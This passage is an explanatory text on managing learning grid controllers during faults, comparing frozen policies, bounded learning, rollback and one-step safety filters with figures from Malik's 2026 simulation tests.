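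An engineer can calculate how a frozen policy will respond to any reading, but may not know what that response will do to a damaged grid. In Malik's 2026 tests on a standard 14-bus grid, a policy that didn't learn during the tests survived an average of 164 of 200 steps under normal conditions, but only about 50 after a line outage. Freezing still makes the policy easier to study, because it won't change while operators are testing it during the event, and the results remain useful in the next event.

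A freeze can also lock in a half-finished update. In the one-parameter example with a push of 1.1, learning raised the estimate to 2.77 during a burst and then brought it back. If an operator had frozen the controller at that peak, each step would have multiplied the deviation by about 1.27, and the output would have grown without limit. A freeze during a staged rollout could leave some substations with the new version and others with the old one, a combination that may be untested.

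The operator should therefore restore a complete snapshot from before the event instead of freezing the learner in its current state. If other controllers have adapted to this one, as in the water-pump example, the operator needs to test the restored versions together.

Freezing learning is a sensible default when a tested snapshot exists, many readings are suspect and the grid hasn't changed much. The case for freezing is weak when the old policy is already making the swings grow.

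### Limits, rollback and safety filters

An operator can also let the controller learn within limits. Suppose the estimate of the generator's influence can move at most 0.2 from its starting value of 0.8. The table shows what one command does to a voltage shortfall. In the first two rows, the readings are accurate and the controller has had time to learn. In the last row, a stuck meter has given 20 readings of zero, and the learner has an adaptation rate of 0.05.

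| Event | Frozen policy | Limited learning | Free learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence falls to 0.5 | 38% remains | 17% remains | None remains |
| Influence rises to 1.8 | 125% excess | 80% excess | None remains |
| Influence stays at 0.8, meter stuck | None remains | 33% excess | 179% excess |

An excess above 100 percent means that the swings grow. Limited learning is never the best choice in this table, but it is the only one that keeps the voltage stable in all three events. That stability depends on the limit, and a larger rise in influence would still make the swings grow. Limiting only the speed of learning would protect less well during a long sensor fault.

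Rollback lets the controller learn until something goes wrong, then restores an earlier version. It keeps the benefits of learning when the data are good, but it acts only after someone detects the problem. By then the controller may already have tripped a line. Rollback therefore suits slow drift better than a sudden burst. A paired simulation should include the real detection delay, since simulating rollback as instant would make it look safer than it is.

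A runtime safety filter checks a policy's commands instead of controlling what the policy learns. Malik's filter simulates each action one step ahead and rejects any that would overload a line. The check doesn't depend on how the policy works, so in principle it could protect against a bad update as well as a bad frozen policy. Malik tested it on 20 simulated events with a line out.

| Controller | Average steps survived, out of 200 | Average peak line load, where 1 is the limit | Average actions rejected |
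|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned policy | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| The same type of policy with a filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level policy with a filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

Adding the filter to the ordinary policy tripled its survival time. The two-level policy, which chooses broad goals and leaves their execution to a separate layer, did better still and rarely needed the filter. Malik didn't report this outage test for the two-level policy without a filter, so it's unclear how much the filter contributed. On a larger grid, even the ordinary policy without a filter lasted all 200 steps, so that test couldn't show whether filtering improves survival.

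Peak load averaged 1.14, so the filter did not keep lines within their limits. According to Malik's implementation notes, it replaced each rejected action with doing nothing, and the only other actions available were to disconnect single lines. Such a filter can block a harmful command but can't supply the one an overloaded grid needs. During a cascade, doing nothing may let the next line overheat. The paper describes a different replacement method elsewhere and still contains a drafting note about missing figures, so its results need independent confirmation.

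The filter also had a perfect model of the grid, because it made its predictions with the same simulator that ran the test. A real filter might receive the same false readings as the learner, or its model might show a tripped line as still in service. It would then approve dangerous commands and reject useful ones. Malik acknowledges that predicting only one step ahead can miss overloads that develop later, and that a real grid would need a fast and reliable approximate model.

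None of Malik's policies learned during the tests, so the results don't show how a filter and a learner would affect each other. The learner could pair a result with the wrong action. Suppose the policy proposes disconnecting a line, the filter substitutes doing nothing, and the voltage recovers by itself. If the learner receives only its own proposal and the good result, it will become more likely to propose the disconnection again. To avoid this, the learner needs to receive the action that the equipment carried out.

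A filter can also hide parameter drift, because the grid may look healthy while the policy proposes worse and worse actions. A rising number of rejections would reveal the drift, and operators could use it as a signal to stop learning and restore an earlier version. To test this, the paired experiment needs runs with and without the filter for both the frozen policy and the learner. The filter's grid model should receive the same late and false readings as the controller, and the filter should run on equipment that the storm can also cut off.
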